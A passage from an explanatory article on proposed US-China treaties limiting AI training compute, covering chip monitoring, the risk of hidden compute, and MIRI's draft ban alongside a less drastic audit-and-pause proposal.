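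Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from military equipment and letting both countries inspect or jointly make the monitoring devices, which would use older, simpler chip technology. This would reduce the danger, but the armed forces of both countries also want to use the most capable models. A treaty that exempted military data centres would let either side hide forbidden training in them, but generals on both sides would probably oppose a treaty that included them.

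The other main objection is that a government could hide the computing. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a country actively concealed its chips, nobody could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The example of a training run on 32,000 chips falls inside that range. They also estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, enough for about thirty such runs at once, although nobody has shown that a single owner holds them.

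Checks could therefore catch a company that broke the limit openly or carelessly, but they would give less protection against a major power that had planned to cheat. Spies and whistleblowers would make cheating riskier, since housing and running thousands of chips takes electricity, as well as builders and engineers who might talk. Whether that is enough depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. If one secret training run could give it a decisive military advantage, its rival might not accept even a small chance of missing that run.

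### The proposed treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has published one of the most complete drafts. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its main rules would be:

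- a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations;
- approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- no more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites;
- restrictions on research into more powerful AI or ways of escaping detection.

The 16-chip rule addresses small sites. On the figures above, 16 chips would need almost five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. They could complete one of 10²² in about 18 days, so the draft would still leave some small violations undetected.

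These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The draft restricts research because better methods would otherwise make small training runs dangerous. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills.

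Governments might use this monitoring to control scientists and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that risk but consider it smaller than the risk of letting a few companies build superhuman AI. They also admit that the plan would give up the American lead, and that a country that kept its chips could leave the agreement and quickly resume training. If a country cheated, the others could start with diplomacy and sanctions and go as far as disrupting its AI projects. That last step would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear powers, and neither government seems likely to accept it in advance.

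*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something less drastic. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Companies could keep building larger models, but Washington and Beijing would have to let outsiders pause work at their most important companies. American officials have not given even their own testing centre, CAISI, that power.

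Neither plan resembles anything the two governments are known to be negotiating. But the MIRI draft allows for a gradual start, with measures to build confidence and share information before any ban.

Each government could do some of the preparation without trusting the other. It could keep better records of its advanced chips, pay for research on monitoring devices and build new AI data centres away from military bases. These steps would cost little compared with the data centres themselves, and would shorten the wait for a limit if Trump, Xi or their successors ever decided they wanted one.
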